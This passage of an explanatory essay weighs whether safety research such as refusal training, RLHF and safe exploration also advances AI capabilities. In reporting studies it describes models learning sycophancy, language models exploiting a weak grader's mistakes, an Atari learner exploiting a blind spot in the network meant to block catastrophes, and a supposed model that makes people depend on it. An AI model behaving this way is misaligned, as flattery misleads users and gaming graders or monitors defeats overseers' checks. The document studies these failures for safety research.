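Several recent methods try to avoid the tax by training on safety and general reasoning together. At each step of training, Sun and colleagues calculate one direction in which to change the model's numbers to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that would damage reasoning. Writing s for the safety direction and r for the reasoning direction, they replace s with

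s′ = s − (s·r / r·r) r

whenever s·r is negative. Suppose a model had only two adjustable numbers, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 2). The safety change would push the first number the wrong way for reasoning. Here s·r is −1 and r·r is 1, so s′ = (0, 2), which leaves the first number alone and keeps the rest of the safety change. The protection is exact only for very small steps.

Sun and colleagues report that training improved safety without reducing reasoning ability in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The same training included mathematics and programming, so the result shows that developers can avoid a loss of reasoning by training on both, but not that safety training alone would preserve it.

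Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report large gains from another combined method in *Safety Mid-Training*. They took models that had only been pretrained and had them write out the relevant knowledge, possible consequences and reasoning for both harmful requests and ordinary problems. The models then trained on about 200 million tokens of this material. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 30.4% to 8.4% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 25.4% to 4.9% in one with eight billion. Average scores on general tests rose from 29.8 to 58.6 in the smaller model and from 70.3 to 77.1 in the larger one.

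These are some of the largest negative taxes on record, but safety training doesn't account for all of the gain. The training material included general problems, and the models were given the correct answers when they wrote it, so they may have learned new facts and methods from it. Models that have only been pretrained are also bad at answering questions in the expected form. The smallest model had the most to gain from learning that form, which may be why its score almost doubled while the largest model's rose by a tenth.

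*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the pretraining data so that models behave better. The effect on general ability was marginal, and the researchers hoped to address it with minor changes.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied the same trade-off from the other side, testing what training for ability does to behaviour, in *Selective Generalization* (2025). They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some of the examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. The model became better at these problems and at finding remainders, which the calculation requires but the examples never mentioned. It also became sycophantic, confirming wrong answers that it could have corrected, mostly in mathematics but also about capital cities and medicine.

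The team tried seven ways of keeping the skill without the sycophancy, using a small set of examples in which the model corrected users about capital cities. Mixing these examples into the training wasn't enough, because giving them enough weight to prevent the sycophancy also reduced the gain in mathematics. More promising methods penalised the model for drifting from its original answers on these examples, or removed conflicting changes much as Sun and colleagues do. The results varied widely between training runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

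Azarbal and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a second experiment, with the model Qwen3-8B. The "task" there was to give harmful medical advice while behaving well on every other subject, so the trade-off was between two kinds of behaviour, and we can learn little about ability from it.

### Refusing, following instructions and reasoning

None of these experiments found that training a model only to refuse improved its abilities. The loss in ability ranged from almost nothing, with Redwood's separate filter, to more than half of a model's reasoning score, and it depended heavily on how researchers wrote the examples. General scores rose substantially only where the training also included general problems. Refusal seems to draw on knowledge that models already have, although *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that existing studies don't show that this kind of training changes only a model's style.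 So the claim that safety work is capabilities work is wrong for refusals, if capability means ability.

Training models to follow instructions is stronger evidence for the claim. It made people prefer a small model to one a hundred times its size, and it improved large models' scores when they were given no examples. Most of these gains seem to come from making existing abilities easier to access. A company may not care whether an ability is new or was already there, because its customers pay for what a model does when they ask, and few will write a careful prompt. But training against other faults seems to have made models worse at following instructions, so fixing different simple behaviours can have opposite effects on ability.

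Correct reasoning is a general ability, so anyone who improves it is doing capabilities research, whatever their motive. In OpenAI's experiment, the improvement came from the reward model and from choosing among many attempts. Lightman and colleagues described training the solution-writing model with those step grades as a natural next step. That would build some of the improvement into the model itself, so it would need fewer attempts to reach a correct solution.

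## Why learning from costly human judgement demands sample efficiency

People marked 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning for OpenAI's step-grading experiment. Most safety researchers can't pay for that much human labour, so critics expect their work to improve sample efficiency in particular.

### What a judgement costs

If a person needs two minutes to read two answers and choose the better one, 200,000 judgements take about 6,667 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. A method that learns as much from 20,000 judgements needs only about 667 hours of that work, or four months.

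Researchers can often spread such costs over many projects. Once somebody has labelled a large collection of photographs, anyone can train an image classifier on it. Judgements of a model's own answers are harder to reuse. *Efficient feedback*, an essay on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, points out that a model's answers change as it learns and differ from those of other models. People may have to keep judging throughout training and then start again with the next model.

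This expense caused the early doubts about RLHF that Christiano describes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He adds that a lot of older alignment work is necessary only if RLHF is "prohibitively sample-inefficient". In that case, researchers would need another way to give an AI goals, such as a formal definition of what people value. If RLHF were affordable, they could concentrate on how human judgement goes wrong.

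A large company can afford a lot of human feedback. *Our approach to alignment research* (OpenAI, 2022) puts the feedback behind InstructGPT at about 20,000 hours, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. But judgements that take longer are a problem even for large companies. Amodei and colleagues consider training an office robot on how happy its user would be with the result after examining it for a few hours. At three hours each, 200,000 such judgements would keep 300 people busy for a year.

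A more efficient method can also leave money for better judgements. If a model needs only a tenth as many judgements, the same budget allows ten times as long for each, or an expert instead of a casual reader. Extra time doesn't always help, though. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

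### How a reward model learns from choices

To compare a reward model's scores with what people chose, the training program uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where exp(r) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves P unchanged. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the favourite. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

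At first the scores are close to meaningless. The program improves them like this:

1. The reward model scores both answers in a comparison, and the formula gives the probability of the choice that the person actually made.
2. The program calculates a penalty, −ln P, where P is now the probability of that choice. If it was 73%, the penalty is 0.31, and if it was only 27%, the penalty is 1.31.
3. The program adjusts the network to raise the chosen answer's score and lower the other one's. The push on each score is proportional to 1 − P, so an unexpected choice changes the model more than an expected one.
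4. It repeats this for all the comparisons, and the researchers test the model on others that they kept out of training.

People sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this by assuming that a person chooses at random 10% of the time, which changes the model's predicted probability of a choice from P to 0.9P + 0.05. Without this adjustment, one careless choice could bring an enormous penalty if the model had been nearly certain of the opposite choice.

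The fitted network scores an answer from its content, without looking up an earlier rating. Training it to score one clear explanation highly tends to raise its scores for other clear explanations, including ones nobody has read. It can therefore score as many answers as the developer has computing time for.

The scores become less reliable as the answers move away from those that people compared. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, a simple table tennis video game, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The full method therefore keeps collecting new comparisons as the system's behaviour changes.

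### From a proposal in 2016 to a working system in 2017

Amodei and colleagues wanted their cleaning robot to learn from more than occasional detailed inspections. It might also use visible dirt and a person's answer to "is the room clean?", which usually predicts the inspection result. The robot would have no reason to sweep a mess under the rug, because that would make the room look clean without improving the inspection result.

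They were also interested in active learning, in which the learner chooses which cases to ask about. In Space Invaders, for example, it might ask how many points it earned when an enemy ship blew up, without asking about thousands of uneventful frames. They wanted such a learner to need fewer feedback requests and less total training time. The second aim, trial efficiency, would be just as useful to someone with no interest in safety.

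*Efficient feedback* also acknowledges the overlap. It proposes three techniques. Active learning and semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples, were already standard topics in machine learning. The third technique was to train an evaluator to predict people's ratings. According to the essay, safety research on these questions would probably be continuous with ordinary research, which would be an advantage.

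In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind put the learned evaluator into practice. They wanted to train systems that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and estimated that they had to reduce the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. The reward model predicted a reward for each moment, added these up over each clip and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. Meanwhile, the learner practised using the predicted rewards.

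People took three to five seconds per comparison on average. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought performance close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and it is unclear how anyone would write a formula that rewards a good backflip.

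OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, counts this as 900 bits of feedback, because a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. By the same count, 200,000 choices carry at most 25 kilobytes, about the size of 4,000 words of plain text. That is too little for a chatbot to learn everything it needs to know about good answers, so it has to learn most of that in pretraining.

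The experiments mainly improved label efficiency. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did, and the researchers estimated that this cut the feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. The learner still needed a lot of practice. To learn to stay level with other cars in the racing game Enduro, it used about 1,300 comparisons but four million frames of play. In Seaquest and Qbert, two other games, it learned more slowly from simulated judgements than from the true reward.

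Trial efficiency improved in some cases. With 1,400 simulated judgements, the robots did slightly better on average than with the true reward. In Enduro, an ordinary learner rarely passes another car by chance, so it gets little to learn from. Human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the learner they trained beat the ordinary one. Rewarding progress in this way helps with other tasks where success is rare, whether or not they relate to safety.

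The researchers also thought that further savings in human labour would soon matter less. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day of computing about $25. A tenfold improvement in label efficiency would cut the total from $61 to about $29, but another tenfold improvement would save only about $3 more. Once labels cost much less than computing, improving label efficiency further saves little money. The savings would be larger if each comparison needed an hour of a doctor's time.

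### Learning without accidents

If a household robot has a one in 1,000 chance of hurting someone on each practice run, 2,000 runs will cause two injuries on average. If it learns the same task in 200 runs, the average falls to 0.2 injuries, which still means an 18% chance of at least one. Needing fewer runs reduces the danger, but a robot that must never hurt anyone also has to recognise a dangerous action before trying it.

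Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to prevent every accident by having a person watch the learner and block dangerous moves. In three Atari games, they counted certain events as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. After about four and a half hours, a second network trained to imitate the person's decisions took over the blocking.

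In Pong and Space Invaders, the system prevented every catastrophe. In Road Runner, where the player's character could die in more varied ways, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. In an earlier attempt at Road Runner, the learner found a place at the top of the screen where the blocking network failed to recognise the danger, and exploited it to score more points. Punishing a learner without blocking it worked less well. In Pong, such a learner had to cause catastrophes again from time to time because it kept forgetting how bad they were.

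Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human time this takes:

total time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, a catastrophic move came up once in 166 observations, and the blocking network needed 120 examples of such moves, so collecting them took a little over four hours. Later in training, catastrophic moves came up only about once in 100,000 observations. If they had been that rare from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

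The proposed remedies include making both the blocking network and the learner more data-efficient, as the critics' argument predicts. But Saunders and colleagues also warn that a more efficient learner can increase the human work, because it soon stops making dangerous moves and so gives the blocking network fewer examples to learn from. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) describes a similar system whose designers kept the learner from quickly learning to avoid obstacles. They withheld the penalty for collisions and sometimes started the learner close to an obstacle, so that people would see enough dangerous moves to label.

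Later methods rely more on what the robot knows beforehand. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) propose a method that starts with a cautious way of acting, which might come from a simulator. At each step the robot adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come. If the total would exceed a fixed limit, the cautious behaviour takes over. The robot tries out bolder behaviour in a learned simulation, where an attempt ends as soon as the cautious behaviour would have to take over. Wendl and colleagues prove that the robot very probably stays within the limit throughout learning, provided the cautious behaviour was safe to begin with and some other assumptions hold.

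Work of this kind often explicitly aims for efficiency. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical limit on how much experience its method needs to find a nearly optimal way of acting. But some of this work only recovers speed lost to safety measures. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to speed up a method that keeps robots within safe limits but slows their learning, especially at first. A robot using the faster version may still learn no faster than one without safety limits.

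The part of a system that keeps it safe can also be separate from the part that helps it learn efficiently. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simple geometric rules keep the robot out of danger, much like the motor cut-off. The robot learns faster because it repeats successful parts of a demonstration whenever it gets stuck. Another manufacturer could copy the demonstration method without the safety rules.

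### Failures too rare to find by testing

After training, someone has to check that the robot is safe enough. If it injures a person on one run in 10,000 and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without an injury is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at 29,956 runs. About 30,000 runs without an injury therefore give 95% confidence that injuries are rarer than one in 10,000 runs. If one injury occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total for the same confidence.

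*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a simple version of this calculation. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, its risk could still be as high as about 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a test with 313 prompts. Even a perfect result on the largest test the paper reviews, with 2,100 prompts, shows only that the rate of harmful answers is probably below one in 700. A chatbot that answers a million requests a day and fails on one in 10,000 will fail a hundred times a day.

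Rare failures also make training harder. Researchers who spent two minutes reading each of 30,000 ordinary outputs from that chatbot would take 1,000 hours and expect to find three failures. They couldn't use a training method that needs thousands of examples of a fault unless they could get examples some other way. Christiano lists making failures rarer than one per training set among the work he finds most exciting, and suggests studying it by deliberately using very little data.

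Better learning doesn't shorten the final test. A robot that learned to avoid injuries from three examples needs as many faultless runs to prove that it's safe as one that learned from 3,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to make testing itself more efficient. The method gives each query a continuous measure of risk, rather than only counting failures, and uses the pattern to forecast what will happen in deployment, which involves orders of magnitude more queries than the test. This gain in efficiency has no obvious use in making a model more capable.

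Researchers can also look for failures deliberately, as Redwood's contractors did when they attacked the injury classifier. An hour spent writing sentences that fool the classifier may produce more useful examples than weeks of reading ordinary stories. The training data then includes more of these rare failures, so the classifier doesn't have to learn from only a few.

### Which simple behaviours need few-example learning

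The cost argument is strongest where examples are expensive, dangerous or rare. Many simple behaviours don't fit that description:

| Behaviour | Source of examples | Need to learn from few |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a word limit | Software can count the words | Very little |
| Refusing openly harmful requests | People or AI models can write requests and refusals | Little |
| Not describing injuries in stories | People or AI models can label stories in bulk | Little for ordinary cases, more for rare mistakes |
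| Following one family's wishes about its home | Only that family can judge | Considerable |
| Giving safe advice about a rare disease | A few specialists can judge, slowly | Considerable |
| Not hurting children while learning to clean | Simulations can help, but real accidents are unacceptable | Considerable |

Redwood did not need sample efficiency because it had people label story excerpts in bulk. Xie, Huang and colleagues needed only ten examples to teach a model refusals because it had already learned a good deal about harm. Neither result required a new way of learning more from each example.

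AI-written feedback can also ease the shortage of human judgement. OpenAI trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. Developers can go further and let an AI model choose between the answers. In the earlier example, the model would make the 200,000 judgements and people would check only a sample. Checking 1,000 would take them about 33 hours, compared with 6,667 hours to make all the judgements themselves. If they agreed with 90% of the sample, they would probably agree with between 88% and 92% of the whole set.

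This would make the system about 200 times as label-efficient, counting only human judgements. But the model in training would still use 200,000 judgements and learn no more from each one than before. The saving comes from using a cheaper judge, so it gives little reason to expect better trial or pretraining efficiency. A reliable AI judge could still speed up AI development, though, because a company can use it to train models for many purposes.

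An AI judge must already understand the behaviour it is judging. We can reasonably expect that for rudeness or an openly harmful request, but less so for an unusual medical case or the unspoken habits of one household. OpenAI also warned that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases and inconsistencies in the assistant. A check of 1,000 judgements would probably miss a serious mistake that occurred once in 10,000, so rare failures remain a problem even when ordinary feedback is cheap.

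Progress in general ability may reduce the number of human judgements needed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the amount of feedback as the first of five challenges for this approach, but suggests that agents which already understand ideas such as fairness and cooperation may need much less of it. Another essay on Arbital argues that the amount of extra feedback needed depends on how much more complicated people's wishes are than the task itself. A robot that can already recognise children and predict what bleach does to them may need only a few corrections. In that case, the label efficiency comes from better pretraining, and safety researchers have benefited from an advance in capabilities rather than caused one.

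## How large the sample-efficiency gains are and whether they spread

Two studies from 2026 found that better methods can greatly reduce the number of judgements a language model needs. Neither tested whether these methods also help a model learn from anything other than judgements, so arguments for or against a wider effect are based mostly on how the methods work.

### Ten times fewer comparisons

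*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient form of RLHF developed at Google DeepMind. It tests this method against offline RLHF, a simple version in which raters compare only answers from the original model, before RLHF has changed it.

The new method updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, so the raters always judge answers from a recent version of the language model. It also adds three techniques.

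The first is a small positive nudge. After the language model writes two answers, the reward model estimates the probability p that a rater would prefer the first. The training program then encourages the first answer with strength p − ½ and discourages the second equally. Earlier methods that updated continuously worked for a while and then collapsed. The DeepMind team prevented this by adding a small number ε to both signals. If p is 0.8 and ε is 0.05 (an invented value), the signals change from +0.3 and −0.3 to +0.35 and −0.25. This probably helps because discouraging an answer doesn't indicate what the model should write instead.

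The second device is a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. The team attached 100 small networks to it. Each network combines a part that learns with a random part that never changes, and gives its own score. Training brings their scores closer together on answers like those the raters have judged, but the scores still differ on unfamiliar answers. The extra networks add less than 5% to the reward model's size.

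The third device uses this disagreement to choose which answers the rater compares. For each request, the language model writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs, and the program sends the rater the pair on which the small networks' predictions vary most. If half the networks give the first answer a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the rater's choice will show which half was wrong. If they all give it 50%, the variance is zero and the choice would provide little information. In one example, which asked whether a comment about watery vegetables was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

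The full method did as well with fewer than 20,000 comparisons as offline RLHF did with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues measured success by how strongly the rater preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 1,000 new requests. They say that earlier work on choosing comparisons reported two- to fivefold savings, on a much narrower range of requests.

The rater was a reward model rather than a person. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model in training, and had been trained on real human feedback. Its choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner's reward model also assumes. Real people get tired and contradict themselves in ways the formula doesn't describe, so the gain in sample efficiency could be smaller with human raters.

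Offline RLHF is also a fairly weak baseline. Developers have known since at least 2022 that collecting new comparisons as the model improves helps, and part of the tenfold gain comes from doing this continuously. The new method also uses more computation per comparison, because the model writes 16 answers for every two that the rater reads.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues expect the saving to grow. They project that a million comparisons with their method would do as much as a billion with offline RLHF. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's results:

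w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of comparisons and w is the win rate against the original model. The fitted number a is where the curve passes 50%, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses shrink.

The projection depends heavily on b. As the new method's budget grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million comparisons, the matching offline budget grows 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion. This requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one, since 50 to the power 2.18 is roughly 5,000. If the true ratio were 1.8, a million comparisons would match about 229 million offline ones, a gain of about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

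The experiment used 200,000 training requests with one comparison each, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as much data as the experiment used. The formula also assumes that both methods keep improving towards a 100% win rate, but Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found existing RLHF methods gain little from much more data. If offline RLHF levels off, the new method could eventually reach a win rate that no number of offline comparisons would match, making the calculated gain infinite.

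A ratio of this kind mostly reflects how little the older method improves with more data. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information under either method, so no method can make a single comparison a thousand times more informative than a well-chosen one. The tenfold gain is the better guide for now because it was measured.

### Learning from an expert's written comments

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied work that an expert can judge well but has little time to read. Their method has a cheap grader do most of the judging, and it works like this:

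1. A fairly weak language model grades answers, and the model in training learns to write answers that get high grades.
2. After a while the grades keep rising but the answers get worse in the expert's opinion, because the model has learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.
3. The expert reads some of the latest answers, writes detailed comments and gives scores.
4. The researchers use the comments to correct the grader, and training continues.

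In the most successful version, they retrained the grader on the expert's comments at fixed intervals without waiting for the answers to get worse.

A stronger AI model acted as the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 judged 1,000-word short stories by Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans by a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for the first experiment in an alignment research project. Using an AI expert let the researchers measure what unlimited expert attention would achieve. They trained each model with the expert scoring every answer, which took on the order of 100,000 scores. This raised the results by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then calculated how much of this improvement each method that used fewer expert scores recovered. For example, recovering 80% on the stories means a gain of about 31 points.

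| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, never corrected | 8% | 39% |
| Expert's guidance added to the grader's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on a small set of comments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on a larger set of comments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

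The large multiples in the second row are less impressive than they look, because Haiku did no better with the expert's guidance than with a grader that never received any. Retraining the grader worked much better, and full recovery came with a three- to tenfold saving.

The expert's written comments mattered a great deal. When Ye and Benton trained a grader only on the expert's scores, the model learned to exploit it within 200 training steps in every round, even though that grader had received as many samples as the one that recovered the whole improvement. Using the comments without the scores worked as well as using both.

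But a comment takes longer to write than a score. Suppose a human expert needs ten minutes to read and score a research plan, and another twenty to explain the score. Using a tenth as many samples would then save 70% of the expert's time, a little over a threefold gain. The experiment measured efficiency in samples, so it doesn't show how much time a person would save.

Unlike the DeepMind team, Ye and Benton gained nothing by choosing which answers to send to the expert. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Ye and Benton tested this only in the version that put five to ten reviewed answers into the grader's instructions. In that version, the wording of the instructions mattered more than the choice of answers.

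The study covered two tasks, with one or two training runs for each method. Haiku and its expert also came from the same company and may judge work in similar ways, which could make the expert easier to imitate than a person.

### Other skills the methods could teach

Neither method is specific to safety. A reward model learns whatever its raters prefer, so a company could use the same procedure to teach a model to write persuasive advertisements or design better machine parts. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists learning from sparse human preferences as a fundamental machine-learning problem that some alignment work addresses.

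The DeepMind study goes well beyond safety. Its requests included writing, programming, mathematics and science, and its introduction presents better data-gathering as a way to learn new capabilities as well as human preferences. Asghari and colleagues also suggest extending the method to AI agents. In one example, two trained models had to work out how far someone had walked. The one trained with offline RLHF made an algebra mistake and answered 33.33 km, while the one trained with the new method correctly answered 50 km. A single problem is weak evidence of mathematical ability, though, and the study reports only the rater's preferences.

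Ye and Benton taught abilities too. A model that can plan a good alignment experiment can probably plan other machine-learning experiments better, although they didn't test this. Even if it can't, a company could repeat the training with an expert in another subject.

Companies would have plenty of uses for such a method. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, says they pay specialists to produce training material for one skill after another. Lawyers write realistic securities filings, and word-processing specialists turn old documents into polished ones. The essay estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the suppliers of this material earn billions of dollars a year. If a company needed a tenth as many expert samples, it could teach perhaps ten skills for the price of one. Teaching more skills for the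 same money is the most plausible way for a gain in label efficiency to speed up AI more widely, and it would work even if training a model on one skill didn't improve its others.

### Where human labels are not the bottleneck

A method that reduces the need for human labels makes almost no difference in mathematics and programming, where software can often check the answers. This limits the method's effect on AI research, much of which is programming. Some effect remains because AI research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running. No program can reliably determine that, and it is the kind of judgement Ye and Benton tried to teach.

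Pretraining is even less suited to these methods, because it has no rater to question and no pair of answers to compare. A developer might use uncertainty estimates to choose training texts, but that would be a different method and would need its own experiments.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 forum post, describes two other ways researchers have improved pretraining efficiency, neither of which uses human judgements. In one, researchers trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had, then added these to the pretraining text. This recovered up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have brought. In the other, a model first practised predicting patterns on a grid that changed according to hidden rules, and later learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times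 as fast.

Using fewer labels also does not reduce the pretraining that makes so few labels sufficient. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reports that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes only a few kilobytes of information, and 20,000 comparisons carry at most 2.5 kilobytes.

Trial efficiency may even get worse. In the DeepMind method, the model writes many answers that no rater ever sees. In Ye and Benton's method, it practises for hundreds of steps between corrections. For a chatbot, these attempts use only computing time, but a household robot could break things or hurt someone while practising.

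Developers are already working on label efficiency without help from safety researchers, so a safety project with the same aim would speed up progress less than it would if they weren't. The DeepMind researchers belong to a group called the Efficient Agent Team. They chose not to publish enough detail for others to reproduce their results, so competitors can copy the general idea but will have to work out the rest.

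Academic researchers are pursuing the same goal. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a model a bonus for exploring kinds of answers that past comparisons have rarely covered. They describe the difference between two answers by a list of numbers ψ, and keep a table V that records which differences have come up before. The bonus is proportional to

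√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

Suppose answers differ only in length and politeness, and V is 100 for length and 4 for politeness because raters have seen many more differences in length. A pair of answers that differs by one unit in length gets an exploration bonus of √(1/100), or 0.1, while a one-unit difference in politeness gets √(1/4), or 0.5, which is five times as large. Zhang and colleagues report better sample efficiency than several competing methods.

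### Whether good generalisation favours capabilities

A method that spread widely might not help safety and capabilities equally. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, gives reasons to expect capabilities to benefit more. It argues that neural networks' bias towards simple solutions helps them stay competent in new situations but does much less to keep them well behaved.

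One reason is that almost any training rewards competence. A model trained on the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, instead of on weather records, will still learn something useful. Far fewer kinds of training produce good values. If raters reward agreeable answers more than sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable, and nothing else in its training corrects this.

Another reason is that a capable system tends to repair its own mistakes in reasoning. The post gives the example of a model that wrongly learns that problems with logarithms usually have answers starting with 2. When it uses this rule to design a bridge, its calculations contradict each other and it can look for the error. A different model might learn to seem nice and also to make people depend on it. It may notice this trait, but it will judge it by the values it already has, and it won't run into a failed calculation that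 shows its trainers wanted something else.

If this is right, learning from fewer examples could mean that a model learns the wrong thing sooner. A more efficient reward model would need fewer comparisons to learn the raters' bias toward flattery. The experiment by Azarbal and colleagues is consistent with this worry, since their model learned sycophancy along with mathematics and was also sycophantic on questions about medicine.

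On the other side, Xie, Huang and colleagues needed only ten examples to make a model refuse harmful requests effectively, so at least one kind of good behaviour can generalise from very little data. Using fewer examples also gives people more time to check each one for the mistakes that the post describes. In Ye and Benton's experiment, written comments produced a grader that was harder to exploit than one trained on the same number of scores. Richer feedback therefore improved the model's training target as well as reducing the amount of feedback needed.

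The post's argument is most convincing for systems that act independently for long periods, because trainers can't foresee every situation. It is less convincing for simple behaviours that people can specify and check, such as refusing an openly harmful request. For those, a method that needs fewer labels would probably help both safety researchers and product developers.

### How models compare with people

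People seem to learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do, which is one reason to think a large general gain in sample efficiency is possible. But sample efficiency can be a misleading measure. People often do things that nobody has done before, so there are no earlier examples to count. We can still give a person and a model the same material and compare how much each learns, but the result depends on the person's prior knowledge and the model's earlier training.

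*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects to the usual comparisons between people and deep learning mainly because they leave out what people already know. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours after almost two decades of learning about objects, movement and other people. The post cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders or monsters by sight. Players then took over twenty minutes to finish instead of under two, because much of their apparent efficiency had come from knowing what those objects usually do.

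The neuroscience and AI writer Steven Byrnes replied that a gap remains even after allowing for this. He said no existing general-purpose algorithm could explore virtual worlds and read for the equivalent of 18 years, and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. The post's author agreed that some ideas are still missing, but thought the small computers in cars were also part of the problem.

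The best models have quickly caught up with people on unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Its scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so it measures something close to trial efficiency. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had published scores of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for a version of Gemini 4 and 100% for GPT-6.2. Several smaller models released that autumn still scored below 6%.

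According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, leading models generally act about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. The organisers had expected even successful models to need much more exploration.

These scores depend partly on the software around the model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a special test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress its record of a long game. The model's training had not changed, so some of its apparent slowness in learning came from losing earlier information.

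People did better in other comparisons, though these involved older or weaker systems. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models chose their own goals while learning an imaginary form of alchemy. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B outperformed people during the learning phase, but most models scored lower than people on later tests of what they had learned. The scores of GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B fell especially sharply. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) reports that people needed only a handful of tutorials, often just one, while an AI agent remained less accurate on the same questions, but the human comparison was too small to be representative.

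The largest gap between people and models is in pretraining efficiency. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or pieces of words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. At 100 trillion, a model trains on 500,000 times as many as a person receives. People also learn from sight and touch, which could account for some of the difference, though the essay argues that blind and deaf people receive much less of this information and are just as intelligent.

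Making models larger would close only a little of this gap. A widely used formula, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, predicts a model's error in predicting text as

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

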